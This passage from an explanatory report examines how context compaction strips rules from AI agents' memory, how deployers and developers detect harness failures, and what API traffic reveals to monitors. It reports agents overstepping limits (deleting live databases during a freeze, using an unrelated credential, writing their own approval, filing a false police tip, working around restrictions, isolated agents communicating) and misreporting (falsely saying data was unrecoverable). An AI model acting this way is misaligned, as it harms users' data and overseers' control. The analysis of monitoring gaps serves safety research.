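Wang and colleagues produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 original runs with five different wordings of "keep going", so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent runs would provide. The sessions in which the summary kept the rule are still a useful comparison. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

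Wang and colleagues then repeated all 100 continuations with the rule restated in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted email in 13 of them. In one of these sessions, it wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Restoring the rule more than halved the failures, but a summary that changed "suggest deletions" to "delete" can evidently still mislead the model.

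### How many rules survive

The same study also planted 15 different rules in long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods it tested kept 17% of them on average. The methods did only slightly better with real constraints from GitHub issues, and none kept more than 28.6% of those.

Rules were more likely to be lost when the history was longer and when they appeared earlier in it. In the tool-use sessions, the best methods kept about 90% of rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer at 100,000. At that length, one of the better methods kept 36% of rules in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the latest message. This is a problem for users, who tend to set the terms of a task at the start. Labelling a rule as important or repeating it helped, but the rule could still be lost.

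These summaries averaged about 1/182 of the original length, and longer ones should lose less. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* by varying the summary's word limit. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived, and with a 15-word limit, 23% did.

Repeated compaction removes more safety instructions than a single round. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compressed 20 real sets of agent instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt behind Claude Code's compaction command. The prompt instructed the model to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round of compression to half length, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained.

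Five halvings leave about 3% of the original length, so some loss was unavoidable. Zerhoudi and colleagues also truncated any output over the limit before counting the surviving rules, which may have removed rules the model had kept. But the 53% figure comes from a single halving in which the model was explicitly asked to preserve the rules, so lack of space is unlikely to explain it.

### What agents do once the rule is missing

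A missing rule causes harm only if the agent then does what the rule prohibited. Chen measured how often this happens, using nine tasks, such as a request to email a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy allows only internal recipients. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. A program checked the final tool call for the prohibited action. The table shows how often each model took that action in three of the conditions.

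| Model | No rule given | Rule in full view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The first column shows that models often take these actions when nobody has forbidden them. Compaction mostly moved the agents back towards that behaviour. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, which Chen attributes to summaries that make the pending task look routine. However, the difference is 16 of 27 runs against 10 of 27, which could be chance.

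In the compacted runs that a separate model judged, some of which included an attacker, the agents broke the rule in none of the 90 where it had survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. The rate in the inbox experiment was similar, at 37%, although the tasks and models were different.

The model that writes the summary can matter as much as the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 seemed immune in the table, where it wrote its own summaries. In a separate test on five tasks, Chen gave GLM-5.1 summaries written by DeepSeek, and it broke the rule 53% of the time. DeepSeek's violation rate fell from 93% to 13% when it worked from GLM's summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, but the agent also matters, since Claude broke the rule only 33% of the time with the same DeepSeek summaries.

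A developer's test of its own model may miss the fault, because a deployer can assign the summarising to a different model. LocalAI's manual page *Context compression* shows a configuration with a separate "fast-summarizer" for this optional feature, which is off by default.

Compaction mainly weakened rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for four widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break such norms even without being instructed to. A standard safety benchmark that concentrates on these norms could therefore show almost no change even when compaction has removed an organisation's own policies.

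The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. In a separate test, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The thirty-day rule is in a system message, the safest of these places, and the employee's instruction is in a user's message, the riskiest. Yue's saved rule, which is in memory, would also be vulnerable.

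Chen found similar failures with other shortening methods and with real frameworks. Keeping only the most recent messages led to a violation rate of 38%, compared with 26% for a written summary in the same test. The rate was 0% when both the oldest and the newest text were kept, because the rule was always in the oldest text. DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs with a summarising component for LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and in all 20 runs with the recent-messages buffer in Microsoft's AutoGen.

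Ying and colleagues isolated the effect of the missing rule more cleanly by writing the summaries themselves. They ran five models on simulated office and engineering tasks that could all be completed without breaking the operator's rules. Partway through each task, the agent gained access to a tool whose use would break one of those rules. In four of the task areas, the agents committed no violations in 100 runs with the full history or in 100 runs with a compacted history that kept the constraints. When the compacted history omitted the constraints, the violation rate was 87%.

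One task was to plan how to undo a failed software release, without carrying out the plan, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The check failed. A model called hy4-preview changed the live system when it worked from a summary that mentioned only the goal and an available fix, but it asked the owner for permission when the summary included the original restriction.

The 87% figure is the rate at which agents misbehaved after a rule was left out of the summary. It doesn't measure how often compaction removes rules, because Ying and colleagues designed those summaries to omit them. They also chose four areas that had produced many violations. The rate was 62% across all ten areas in that part of the study, and 48% in the customer-refund task. It also varied by model, from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. In a content-moderation task, hy4-preview still asked before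 suspending accounts, even though no instruction to do so remained, while DeepSeek suspended five accounts.

### When the rule is still there

Models can also neglect instructions that remain in a long input. Chen's review of earlier work cites findings that models use information in the middle of long texts poorly and violate prohibitions more often as a conversation grows. A better summary would not directly fix these failures, because nothing was removed from the context.

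In the compaction experiments, disobeying a rule that was still in context seems to have been a smaller problem than losing the rule to compaction. Wang's agent obeyed the rule in histories of up to about 100,000 tokens. Chen's control runs produced no violations, and GLM-5.1 also behaved correctly in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, though that is short by current standards.

But agents sometimes broke rules that were still in their context. In the first part of *The Missing Boundary*, which used six other task areas, agents with their constraints intact took a prohibited action in about 9% of the runs where one was available. The paper's headline figure of 0% comes from later tasks. The 13 deletions after Wang's restated rule are another example. An investigator could separate the causes by restoring the exact rule and rerunning the same step many times. If violations fell sharply,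 that would suggest the missing text had caused many of them, and any that remained would need another explanation.

Reducing one of the two problems can also make the other worse. Keeping more of the history avoids deletion but makes the model work with longer text. Compacting early keeps each input short and preserves more rules each time, but a long session then needs more compactions, and Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

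### Pinned rules, typed memory and permission checks

The simplest repair is to pin the rule, which means storing it outside the history and inserting it word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models Chen tested and added about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. However, Chen also found that someone able to plant text in an agent's input could make compaction more likely to drop a rule, and could sometimes get the agent to ignore even a pinned one.

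Pinning a rule requires identifying it first. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small model that reads each user message, extracts any lasting instruction and adds it to a separate list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the planted rules, depending on the type of session. On two-choice questions about what to do next, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%.

The method was weakest on rules about actions, such as not sending email without approval, and missed about one in eight of them. It also checks only users' messages, so it would miss a policy in a file. Because it only adds to the list, the employee's "don't issue any until I confirm" would stay there after the confirmation, next to a newer message that contradicts it.

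Typed memory extends the idea to everything an agent stores. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort each line into one of five types: constraints, procedures, beliefs, preferences and past events. Their system keeps constraints and procedures word for word, compresses beliefs and preferences, and may drop past events. If the constraints and procedures alone don't fit in the available space, the system flags the result as unsafe so that a rule isn't lost unnoticed. The system preserved all constraints when the text was shortened to half its original length, and 80% when it was shortened to a tenth.

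Those scores count only the lines that a classifier had already labelled as constraints, which the system is designed to keep. Labelling them is harder. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "must" or "never", but it limits what a medical agent may safely recommend. A language model recognised 62% of rules phrased as plain statements when asked to sort lines by type, and 90% when asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe. About half of the safety sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues sampled from US drug labels were phrased as plain statements.

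Permission checks in code, like the shop's $50 limit, still hold when a rule has dropped out of the context. If the shop's software refused every refund in the kettle batch until an employee pressed a button, a model that had lost the instruction could still request refunds, but none would go through. In the first part of Ying and colleagues' study, the 600 runs in which no prohibited action was available produced no violations, even when the constraints had vanished and the task was urgent. The study counted only violations that had an actual effect, so these runs could not have produced any. The result therefore illustrates why permission checks work more than it measures how well deployers apply them.

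The drawback is that someone has to anticipate the rule. The shop can code a $50 limit in advance, but probably not every temporary instruction that an employee might type. A general approval step for refunds, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo would cover the worst cases. Pinning suits instructions about tone, scope or method, which code can't easily check. Pinning alone seems a poor choice for deletions, because Wang's agent sometimes deleted email even when the rule was still in its context.

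### What reaches the developer

Suppose the refund agent compacts its history and then refunds 30 customers without the employee's confirmation. The first request to the developer's API after compaction contains the system prompt, the three tool definitions, a summary about faulty kettles and an instruction to continue. It looks like an ordinary request from a shop that wants refunds issued and never asked the agent to wait for confirmation, so the model's refund calls are a reasonable response to it.

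The agent's own commentary is unlikely to reveal that a constraint is missing. In the runs that Ying and colleagues examined, its status messages still sounded confident and on task after the constraint had gone. Refunding $35 or emailing a lawyer is normal business for many customers, and the refund is wrong only because of the missing instruction. A monitor that looks for obviously harmful content is therefore unlikely to flag either action.

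The developer may have received the safety instruction earlier, in the requests sent before compaction. If the harness used the same developer's model to write the summary, the developer's servers also handled the request that contained the instruction and the reply that omitted it. To find the fault, someone would have to keep those requests and replies, link them into one session and compare them. If another company's model wrote the summary, the developer would not have the summary request or its reply.

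Truncation on the server can mislead an investigator in the other direction. With OpenAI's "auto" setting, the shop's software may send the complete history, including the employee's rule, and the server then drops the beginning before the model reads it. A log of the incoming request would still contain the rule, so without a record of what was cut, the refunds would look like disobedience by the model.

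## Failures in deployment and how developers heard of them

When an agent fails inside a product, the company that trained the model, the company that runs the harness and the customer can each blame a part that someone else supplied. A researcher in a laboratory can find out which part was at fault by running the same model in a different harness. Outsiders can seldom do this after a real incident, but they can still ask whether the same model would have behaved safely with a different prompt, tool, permission or filter.

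### A test for blaming the harness

The full test needs two comparisons. Developers first change one part of the harness and keep the same model. If the failure disappears, or becomes much rarer over many runs, that part was a cause. They then run a different model in the original harness. If the failure disappears there too, the original model was also a cause.

In the chemistry experiments, the DrugAgent harness made GPT-5.2 comply with far more of the direct harmful requests but had no such effect on GPT-6-Luna. Changing either the harness or the model would therefore have prevented most of the failures.

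If the test allowed any alternative harness, every failure would count as the harness's fault, because a filter that blocks all output prevents any failure. The alternative has to be one that a careful deployer could have chosen beforehand and that leaves the product useful.

A change in permissions can also prevent the harm without improving the model's behavior. The developer still has reason to care about a refund that the shop's $50 rule blocked, because the same model may attempt a similar refund for another shop that has no such rule.

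### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sells online. It has a microphone and a speaker, and a commercial language model generates its replies over the internet. In 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and owners could choose others on a web page.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the bear and two other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They also bought a fourth toy, but it could not hold an internet connection. They asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

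In brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs, though Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject. When running GPT-4o, Kumma also said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Longer conversations went much worse. After some talk about the cartoon character Peppa Pig, a researcher mentioned "kink", and Kumma explained several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions it described sex positions and brought up sexual roleplay unprompted. When running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, it also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

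The other two toys come closest to showing what a different harness would have done. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model, avoided adult topics even in long conversations. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so a conversation could not drift very far. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but PIRG could not establish which models the two toys used, so the comparison is only suggestive.

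The match instructions provide a rough version of the second comparison, because the same bear still gave answers unsuitable for a child when it ran another company's model. FoloToy evidently had no filter that reliably caught such answers, whichever model produced them.

GPT-4o is also partly to blame. Murray and colleagues point out that OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and the worst conversations were long. FoloToy put a model that was not meant for young children into a toy and did too little to restrain it, and the model went along with the conversation. FoloToy seems more to blame, since two competitors avoided the worst of these answers with fairly ordinary measures.

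In December 2025, R.J. Cross of PIRG retested FoloToy's bear with the same questions about kink and matches, and it deflected both, according to Mashable's *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026). FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, credited stricter content rules and tighter limits on topics. But the company may have changed the model at the same time, so the retest doesn't show that the harness alone caused the improvement.

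### The suspension and the disputed return

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to PIRG that the suspension was "for violating our policies", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit.

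The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. Accounts of which model it then used conflict:

- In late November, FoloToy's website said that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025).
- At about the same time, FoloToy's web portal offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. It was unclear which model was the default, and neither company commented.
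- On December 12, Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, described the bear as using GPT-4o mini.
- Cross could still select GPT-5.1 from the menu in December. OpenAI told Mashable that it had not reversed the suspension but did not explain how its model could appear to work, and Wang did not answer the question.
- In March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, and OpenAI again told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked, according to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

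The headline said that OpenAI had restored access, but the evidence was only a menu on FoloToy's own site that listed GPT-5.1. That listing may have been false. FoloToy may instead have opened a new account under another name, bought access through a reseller, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case the menu was still wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. But if the menu was accurate, closing one account did not stop the product from using OpenAI's model.

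### Why OpenAI's monitoring did not visibly catch it

OpenAI says it checks how companies use its API. A spokesperson told Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, that "we monitor and enforce" the rules protecting minors, and in later statements the company mentioned classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as acceptable and harmful. But the first public action against FoloToy came after a consumer group bought one of its bears.

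One possible reason is that the text did not look like a violation. Adults may discuss sexual practices with a chatbot, and these conversations were unacceptable because the listener was likely a child. A developer would have to learn the listener's likely age from the system prompt, the child's own words or knowledge of what the customer sells. If the toy turned speech into text before calling the model, the request would not have included the sound of the child's voice.

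Monitoring might also have found few sexual conversations, or none, before the researchers began testing. The testers were adults who introduced the sexual topics themselves, sometimes persistently, and PIRG accepts that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions.

Or the classifiers may have worked without any visible result. OpenAI told Mashable that it warns or suspends a customer whose product for minors breaks its rules. A warning may not become public, so the fact that OpenAI hadn't suspended the customer earlier doesn't prove that nobody there had noticed anything.

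OpenAI may not have known that the account belonged to a toymaker, because it asks new customers very little. When PIRG signed up for developer access with five companies, only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it, Landymore reports. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each. OpenAI's sales team discusses deployment and safety with what the company calls managed customers, but a small company with a credit card can start without any such conversation.

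Still, OpenAI could identify FoloToy's access within a day of the report, so it had probably lacked only a reason to look. It could do less about a toy rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo, which advertises the toy as running on GPT-4o mini. After PIRG published a video in December 2025 of the rabbit discussing kink, OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. It was investigating whether Alilo used the API at all.

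Before publishing the November report, PIRG asked OpenAI what it thought of other companies putting its models into products for children. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies and said it monitors for violations. The published account doesn't say whether PIRG mentioned Kumma or shared its transcripts then, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored a specific warning.

### The Replit deletion

The harm in Kumma's case came from what the model said, whereas in two well-known failures of coding agents it came from what the harness allowed the model to do.

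Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent also wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin later restored it by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

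The model ran a destructive command during a freeze. It could reach customer data because Replit's apps kept test and live data together. Replit's announcement of the fix, carried by the aggregator PulseAugur, confirms that apps had until then used "a single database" for both. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that they shared a database.

A different prompt would probably not have prevented the deletion, since eleven warnings did not. Some of the warnings may no longer have been in the model's context, because Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, but this is unclear from SaaStr's account. Limiting the agent to read-only access would almost certainly have saved the data. According to Replit's documentation, its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. A deletion command sent to that copy does nothing.

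The harness also contributed to the false statement about recovery, because the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit has since provided it. But the model contributed too, since it could have said that it lacked the information.

SaaStr is less satisfied with Replit's response to the ignored freeze. Replit added a planning mode that lets users discuss a project with the agent without risking changes to it, but SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze once the agent is building again.

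Replit appears to have learned of the failure from Lemkin's public complaints. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began a July 20, 2025 post with "We saw Jason's post" and promised a refund and a postmortem. SaaStr's account does not name the model inside the agent, so readers cannot tell from it which developer should have heard about the deletion or whether that developer did.

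### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, which hosted the data, removed the database and the backups stored with it.

The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had not realised that it also allowed deletions. Railway's API carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

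Part of this story comes from the agent's own explanation afterwards, and *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026) advises readers to treat such details with caution. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. The deletion and the extent of the token's access are more certain because they don't depend on the agent's account. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

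The test points to several parties. A token limited to domains would have stopped the deletion, and PocketOS and Railway each had some control over that. A confirmation step in Railway's API or in Cursor's harness would have let a person refuse. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway later told Business Insider that it had recovered the data and that the call had used an old endpoint, which it has since patched.

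None of these changes would have altered Claude's decision to use a credential it had found in an unrelated file and to delete something without first checking what it was. That decision is the part of the incident Anthropic can act on, and it's easy to overlook when an account focuses on the badly scoped token. Nobody has published a rerun of the task with a different model, so we don't know whether another model would have stopped to ask.

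Crane's post made the deletion public the next day. Anthropic could have read about it then, but may have first learned of it earlier or later.

### When the developer runs the harness

If the main obstacle were that developers can't see other companies' harnesses, they should catch failures quickly in their own. The record is mixed.

xAI trains the Grok models and also runs the Grok bot on the social network X. On July 8, 2025 the bot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In a statement four days later, xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the bot, which had added outdated instructions to its prompt. Among other things, they told the bot not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The change had been live for 16 hours, and xAI said that it was independent of the underlying model.

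xAI says that it ran experiments on the wording to find which instructions were responsible. That is the first comparison of the test, carried out properly, and xAI could do it because it had both the model and the exact prompt. The experiments support blaming the harness, but they don't clear the model. An instruction to be blunt and match a user's tone does not ask for praise of Hitler, and a more robust model might not have supplied it. xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, which are easier to replace than a model.

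xAI said its staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8, hours after the change. It also thanked X users for feedback that had helped identify the problem. Part of the warning therefore came from the public, even though the prompt, the model and the platform were all under related ownership.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to find and report it. The tip could not have reached the police without live internet access, which Anthropic has since suspended in all its internal evaluations. But the model's behavior also contributed, since it wrote and sent the tip, and in most of the cases Anthropic described, Claude had worked around a restriction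 where it should have stopped. OpenAI also failed to notice at the time that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another in its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation.

A developer that runs the harness can diagnose a failure much more easily, but someone still has to notice it. The Grok posts were public and offensive, and xAI reacted within hours. The police tip was a single web form among a great many agent actions. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that how quickly a failure is detected depends at least as much on how visible the harm is as on who runs the software.

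### How well outside reports work

For harnesses that other companies run, the first public warning in these cases came from a watchdog or a customer.

Watchdogs have the advantage of testing the finished product. PIRG could buy FoloToy's bear and talk to it without needing the system prompt or code. Its report also recorded which model was running in the most serious tests, the detail a developer needs most. But PIRG covered three working toys in a market that, by its own count, has more than 1,500 companies in China alone.

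Watchdogs also need to know which model a product uses. OpenAI's customers need written permission to disclose publicly that a product uses its technology, although those on its developer platform may name a specific model, according to Mashable. Cross objects that this restriction makes it harder to connect problems in different toys that share a model. Toymakers' own claims are a poor substitute for disclosure. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems, but some misspelled the product names or claimed to use Google's as well.

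Journalists added to PIRG's work by continuing to check after the suspension, which revealed the GPT-5.1 menu. Their questions also led OpenAI to give answers it had not volunteered, such as that there was no traffic from Alilo's domain. But journalists can introduce mistakes, especially about which model produced which response.

Customers' complaints reached developers fastest. Crane published within a day, and according to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive announced changes within 72 hours of the deletion. Both customers, like Summer Yue, the Meta director whose inbox an agent began deleting, could expect people in the industry to read their posts. A complaint from a small shop whose agent refunds the wrong customers may never get past a support form. Customers also can't see how the product works internally and may not know which model it uses.

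Apart from the model developer, harness vendors are best placed to explain a failure, because they have the code, the permissions and often the logs. They also have the least reason to publicise one. Replit and Railway each repaired their own component after a customer complained in public. Neither company said in its published response whether it had told a model developer about the failure. A vendor that can fix the problem itself, for example by separating two databases, may see no need to.

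Incident databases make it possible to look for patterns in these stories, but they collect them only after others have reported them. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page relies on press reports, so a developer that follows the news would learn little from it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries and carries a warning that they are not the OECD's official views. Its entry *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o, although PIRG got them from Mistral's model, so an investigator who relied on the entry would look for the fault in the wrong company's model. Another entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

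With all these channels, the developer learns of a failure only after it happens. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, told Mashable that when a developer suspends a customer on learning of a violation, "the damage has already been done", and argued for vetting partners in advance. OpenAI holds that its customers are solely responsible for what their products output. Customers do control more of the product, but Chien replies that a company of OpenAI's size is better able to detect risks across many products. Her argument is hard to dispute when the traffic reaches OpenAI's servers, but much weaker when it doesn't, which may be the case with Alilo.

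The known cases are also a biased sample, because a failure becomes public when it is shocking, when it harms someone with an audience, or when a tester happens to buy the product. Counting these reports is therefore a poor way to estimate how often harnesses fail. In the table, "delay" means the time until the developer knew of the failure or, if no source gives that, the closest interval on record.

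| Case | Component at fault | Harness operator | How the developer learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear, 2025 | Weak filtering and the choice of model; GPT-4o's safeguards in long conversations | FoloToy | PIRG's report, as far as is public | Suspension one day after the report; time since the fault began unknown |
| Alilo rabbit, 2025 | Unknown | Alilo | PIRG's findings or a reporter's questions | Unknown |
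| Replit deletion, July 2025 | One database for test and live data; the model's decision to run a destructive command | Replit | Unknown; Replit itself cited the customer's post | Unknown for the developer; Replit announced changes within 72 hours |
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Overly broad token and no confirmation step; the model's decision to delete without checking | Cursor | Not established; the founder posted publicly | Public after one day |
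| Grok posts, July 2025 | Outdated instructions in the prompt; the model's response to them | xAI | Its own observation and feedback from X users | Hours |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Live internet access; the model's decision to submit the tip | Anthropic | Its own investigation | About two months |

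## What API traffic shows a developer

Suppose the broken kettle cost $80. The shop's software holds the refund until an employee approves it. The payment service then sends the money, and the harness calls the model again so the model can email the customer. If the shop uses the developer's own API, this last request contains most of what the developer will receive about the refund.

| Part of the request | What the developer can learn | What stays hidden |
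|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent handles refunds for a shop and must ask staff about purchases older than thirty days | The $50 limit, which exists only in the shop's code |
| Tool definitions | The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email | How the tools work and which calls the shop blocks |
| Conversation history | The customer's complaint and the model's earlier outputs | Anything the harness has already cut or summarised |
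| Tool results | The order record and a line reporting an $80 refund | Whether the money moved and whether a person approved it |

The employee's approval appears in the request only if the shop's programmers included it in the tool result. "Refund of $80 issued" is all the information the model needs, so many programmers would leave the approval out. A refusal is easier to detect, because the model needs some explanation of why the customer got no money.

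The developer also has the model's reply but doesn't know what happened to it afterward. The shop may run a filter that deletes promises of free shipping, or have an employee check every email before it goes out. If the conversation continues, the next request may contain the corrected email, and the developer could detect the change by comparing it with the model's original output. The developer can't make that comparison if the conversation ends with the reply.

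A developer that monitors only requests and replies can therefore raise false alarms and miss real problems. For example, it may flag a rude email that the shop's filter caught, but overlook a polite reply about a refund that went to the wrong customer.

### Visibility by route

The developer receives this data on only some of the four routes to a model. Among the cloud resellers, Microsoft Foundry sends requests to Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a manual page for Claude Code. For Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the page lists encryption keys that Amazon and Google manage, which suggests that those companies hold any stored text.

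| Route | Where the request goes | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer's servers | The full request and the model's reply |
| Cloud reseller | For Claude, Anthropic's infrastructure through Foundry; apparently the cloud company's systems through Bedrock and Vertex | The full request through Foundry; otherwise whatever the cloud company passes on |
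| Third-party host | The host's servers | Nothing, unless the host passes it on |
| Self-hosted open weights | The deployer's own machines | Nothing, unless the deployer reports it |

When a software vendor such as Cursor sends a prompt to a developer's API under its own account, the developer receives the full finished prompt, but the account identifies the vendor. It doesn't identify the programmer who typed the question, or that programmer's employer, unless the vendor adds this information.

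The developer can't use traffic to study deployments on the last two routes. Published research on API traffic therefore leaves out most harnesses built on open-weight models and all harnesses that run on other developers' models.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn from API traffic. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use. It studied single tool calls so that it wouldn't have to guess how each customer had built its agent.

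Claude classified every call using the system prompt and the conversation history up to that point. It scored the risk of each action from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (potentially substantial harm), and used a similar scale to score how independently the agent seemed to be working. It also judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

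The main results were reassuring. Agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, made 80% of the tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does every time it closes a case.

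These are shares of tool calls, and the shares of agents could be very different. Suppose one programmer approves 300 edits by a coding agent, while 100 shop agents make three unsupervised calls each. A person is then involved in half of the 600 calls, but with only one of the 101 agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many successive calls, such as software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the total.

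The word "appeared" also matters, because Claude could judge a safeguard only from text in the request. A classifier would probably count the refund agent's instruction to ask staff about old purchases as a safeguard, but miss the stronger $50 rule, which doesn't appear in the request unless a tool result mentions it.

### Why 73% is an upper bound

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications of human involvement by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it decided that no person was involved, but sometimes wrong when it decided that someone was. If, for example, one in ten of those latter judgments were wrong, the true share with human involvement would be about 66%.

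The mistakes come from text written by people who aren't directing the agent. An agent that checks forum posts for abuse receives a person's words in every request, but the person who wrote the post isn't supervising it. It's also unclear whether a customer talking to the refund agent should count as a human in the loop, since the customer takes part in the conversation but has every reason to accept a refund that the shop wouldn't have approved. Finding "a human in the loop in some way" therefore doesn't show that someone who could stop a bad action was watching.

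The 73% figure may also understate human involvement. Anthropic notes that a person may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone, like the employee who approves the $80 refund, and that this review doesn't show in the agent's API traffic. The 73% is thus an upper bound on the involvement that someone could recognise from the requests, and customers may carry out more human review than that.

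Human involvement was also less common in more complex tasks. Claude identified it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks. The averages across all calls therefore overstate how often humans are involved in the most complex work.

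### Tests that look like real work

The group of calls with the highest average risk, 6.0, consisted of attempts to build hidden backdoors for stealing access keys. Other risky groups in the study involved moving metallic sodium around a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

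A test and a real deployment can produce identical requests because the model only receives text from its tools. If the shop tests its refund agent with a fake payment service, that service returns "Refund of $80 issued", just as the real one would. A good tester makes the test as similar to real use as possible, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Counting every suspicious call as a dangerous action would exaggerate the harm that agents do, and a developer that acted on such a count might suspend security researchers. But a developer that assumed all such calls were tests could overlook a real theft. Information from outside the request, such as the customer's occupation or notice of a planned security exercise, could help distinguish tests from real misuse.

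### How Clio finds patterns without showing conversations

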